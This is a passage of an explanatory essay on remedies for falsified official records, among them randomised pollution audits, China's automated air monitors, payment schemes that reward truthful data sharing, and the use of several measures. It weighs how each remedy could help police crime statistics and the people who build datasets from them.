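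Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution itself had also fallen, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above it. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most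 extreme readings.

This is the strongest evidence for any of these remedies, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and traced the effects from the records to the pollution itself. But they tested the parts together, so it's unclear which ones were necessary. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Rewarding accuracy may also be safer than increasing penalties, which Gibilisco and Horz showed can in theory increase misreporting.

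A police force could copy most of this. An outside body could choose the auditors, pay them from its own budget and have someone else repeat a share of their work. The repeat checks would be harder for crime records than for chimney emissions. A checker can usually measure the same chimney again ten days later, but to check the record of an assault they would have to phone the victim and ask what happened.

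### Removing the human recorder

Some records can be made without an official writing them. China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its major cities in 2000 and used it to judge local governments. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue sky day". From 2003, a city needed blue sky days at least 80% of the time, later 85%, to qualify for a national environmental award.

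If officials had reported honestly, days just below 100 should have been about as common as days just above it. But *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a sharp break at this cut-off in figures from 37 large cities between 2000 and 2009. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) found suspicious figures for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) in about half the cities they studied. Cities tended to report these figures on days when manipulation was hardest to detect. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated that officials had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue sky days each year.

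Tests like these can find cheating only around the cut-off. An official who takes 30% off every reading leaves no break at 100. The extent of the cheating became clearer after the central government began automating the monitoring stations in 2012. Local officials had previously collected the readings and sent them in without any outside check. The automated stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, and software raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations conflicted.

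*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities before and after the change. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level afterwards. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The stations also used the same instruments for PM10 as before. Reported sulphur dioxide, which seldom affected a city's index, didn't change significantly.

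Of the 74 cities the researchers could analyse separately, 33 showed a clear jump. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results and found that handling the weather data differently did not overturn them.

Reliable new readings can also help correct old ones. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on data recorded after automation to predict PM10 from satellite measurements and the weather. They then used it to estimate what the earlier readings should have been, and the corrected average was 29% higher than the reported one. A developer could train on the corrected figures, provided that the relationship between the satellite measurements and pollution on the ground hadn't changed.

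Officials adapted to automatic monitoring by interfering with the sensors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe local authorities spraying water near them. In the city of Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment and took it out when the readings became too low to be believable. In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private companies, which it chose and paid. Local governments could still hire the same companies for other work, such as running extra monitoring stations.

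Cities signed contracts with a company more often once it controlled their readings. Before the change, about 12.5% of the city-company pairs that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018 signed a contract in a typical quarter. Afterwards, the chance that a city signed one with its own monitoring company rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other companies. The increase was concentrated in cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

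After a city hired its monitoring company, reported pollution fell by 3% to 5%, but satellite measurements didn't change significantly. Fisman and colleagues interpret this as companies providing flattering readings in exchange for contracts. That seems likely, although satellite measurements match ground readings only loosely and could miss part of a real improvement that small. The cities also chose when to sign, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial.

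After a city hired its monitoring company, officials also became less likely to penalise factories within 15 kilometres of a station for air pollution, compared with factories 30 to 45 kilometres away, where penalties increased. The factories near the stations tended to be larger and dirtier. Inspection software trained on those penalties could learn to send inspectors to the smaller, cleaner factories.

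Accurate sensor readings can still mislead if officials reduce pollution only while someone is watching. BIV reported that in 189 Chinese cities, the average pollution index was about 4.8% lower than usual during the cities' annual political meetings, which last around five days. A model trained on readings from those meetings would underestimate pollution for the rest of the year.

Automatic recording suits air pollution because a sensor can measure it directly. Police have to judge whether to classify a missing television as a burglary or a theft, but they could still automatically record some of the facts around that decision, such as when a call came in and when officers arrived.

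### Paying people to agree

An agency with no sensor or outside list to check against might compare its record-keepers with one another. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment scheme for organisations that pool data, such as companies training a model together. The scheme adapts a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same source.

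Suppose ten hospitals report how long their patients waited. To score one hospital, the scheme picks a random wait from the other nine, say 20 weeks. It then calculates what share of the other patients at those nine hospitals waited 20 weeks or less. It also makes the best possible guess at that share using only the data from the hospital being scored and what everyone knew beforehand. The hospital's penalty is the square of the difference between the guess and the share.

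If 60% of the other hospitals' patients waited 20 weeks or less and the first hospital's data lead to a guess of 55%, the penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025. If the hospital hides its long waits and the guess rises to 80%, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. An honest hospital also reduces its expected penalty by supplying more data. With 100 patients of its own and about 900 from the others, its average penalty would be at most about 0.0028.

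Clinton and colleagues prove that a hospital minimises its expected penalty by reporting truthfully when the other hospitals do. The proof covers any kind of false report, including made-up patients. In experiments with text and images, contributors who padded their data with AI-generated examples received larger penalties.

The guarantee depends on the other hospitals being honest. If they all hid their long waits, 80% of their reported patients might have waited 20 weeks or less. A hospital that also hid its long waits would then have a penalty close to zero, while the only honest hospital, with a guess of 55%, would have a penalty of 0.0625. Police commanders who all answer to the same chief for the same figures could easily all end up misreporting, even without agreeing to do so.

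The scheme also assumes that everyone's data come from the same source, so a hospital that really treats people faster would look dishonest, as would an unusually safe police district. The proof includes no incentive other than the penalty, but a manager who could lose a job over long waits might accept a small fine. The scheme is better suited to companies tempted to pad their data than to officials who all benefit from the same omission. Adding patients' own reports to the comparison would help, but the agency would then have a second source and might not need the scheme.

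### Using more than one measure

All these remedies are meant to make a figure more accurate. In *Measuring What Matters*, a chapter of a World Bank handbook on government data, Bridges and Woolcock argue that agencies should also depend less on any one figure. They call for a "balanced data suite", which combines numbers with interviews, local knowledge and the judgement of experienced staff.

Besides falsified figures, they warn that managers who rely too heavily on numbers may mistake easy targets for success, treat measuring as a substitute for managing, and lose sight of the problem they set out to solve. In response, the chapter recommends four principles:

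- Protect the people who handle data from pressure, with outside oversight and a safe way to report it.
- Measure the problem itself, such as whether children can read, instead of activities such as hiring teachers.
- Use interviews and other qualitative evidence, along with an explanation of how a policy should work and how long it should take.
- Leave room for judgement about things that nobody can measure well.

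One of their examples shows that even an accurate figure can mislead. When English hospitals had to compete, waiting times fell but more patients died after heart attacks. Buyers of hospital care could see waiting times but not deaths, and hospitals seem to have cut services that affected survival. A count of deaths would have revealed this, whereas a better audit of waiting times would not have.

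Bridges and Woolcock support their case with examples like this one, not with a test of agencies that adopted a balanced suite of measures. More measures can also give a manager more chances to pick a flattering one. They note that the Indian state of Tamil Nadu once had 817 indicators of how well it delivered education, none of which measured whether pupils were learning. A few measures from people with different incentives would be more useful than hundreds from the same department.

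### Choosing and combining remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | What it catches | How officials could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists | Sound arithmetic, but a fragile assumption | Low, if agencies can link their records | Missing events, including some on neither list | Omit events that the other list also tends to miss |
| Estimating false reports from their consequences | Simulations and one Medicare study | Low, if honest data exist | The rate of false entries, but not which ones | Influence the supposedly honest data |
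| Independent auditors | A randomised trial | About 45,000 rupees per audit in Gujarat, against 24,000 before | Particular false entries | Find another way to reward the auditor |
| Automatic recording | Before-and-after data from 123 cities | Over 2 billion yuan, by an early estimate for China's network | False readings of things that a sensor can measure | Tamper with the sensor or win over its operator |
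| Paying for agreement | Proofs and experiments on shared data | Low, apart from the payments | One dishonest reporter among honest ones | All leave out the same things |
| Several measures | Case studies | Staff time | Harm that one target hides | Emphasise whichever measure looks best |

An agency could use the cheap methods to decide where to use the expensive ones. If the two-list estimate suggests that a district's records omit 30% of assaults, auditors can start there. They should also check some districts at random, because commanders who learn which patterns attract auditors will try to avoid them.

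A random audit needn't cost much for a police force that already keeps recordings of emergency calls. Auditors could pick 100 calls about possible crimes in each of seven districts, phone the callers, and compare their accounts with what officers recorded. If a district recorded about 70% of these crimes, its estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a district that recorded nearly all of them. The auditors would have to choose the calls after officers had closed the cases, so that nobody could give those callers special treatment.

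The same 700 cases would give the developer a held-out test set with labels that commanders didn't control, which the police database can't provide. The sample would still leave out victims who never phoned, so the force would need a household survey to learn about them.
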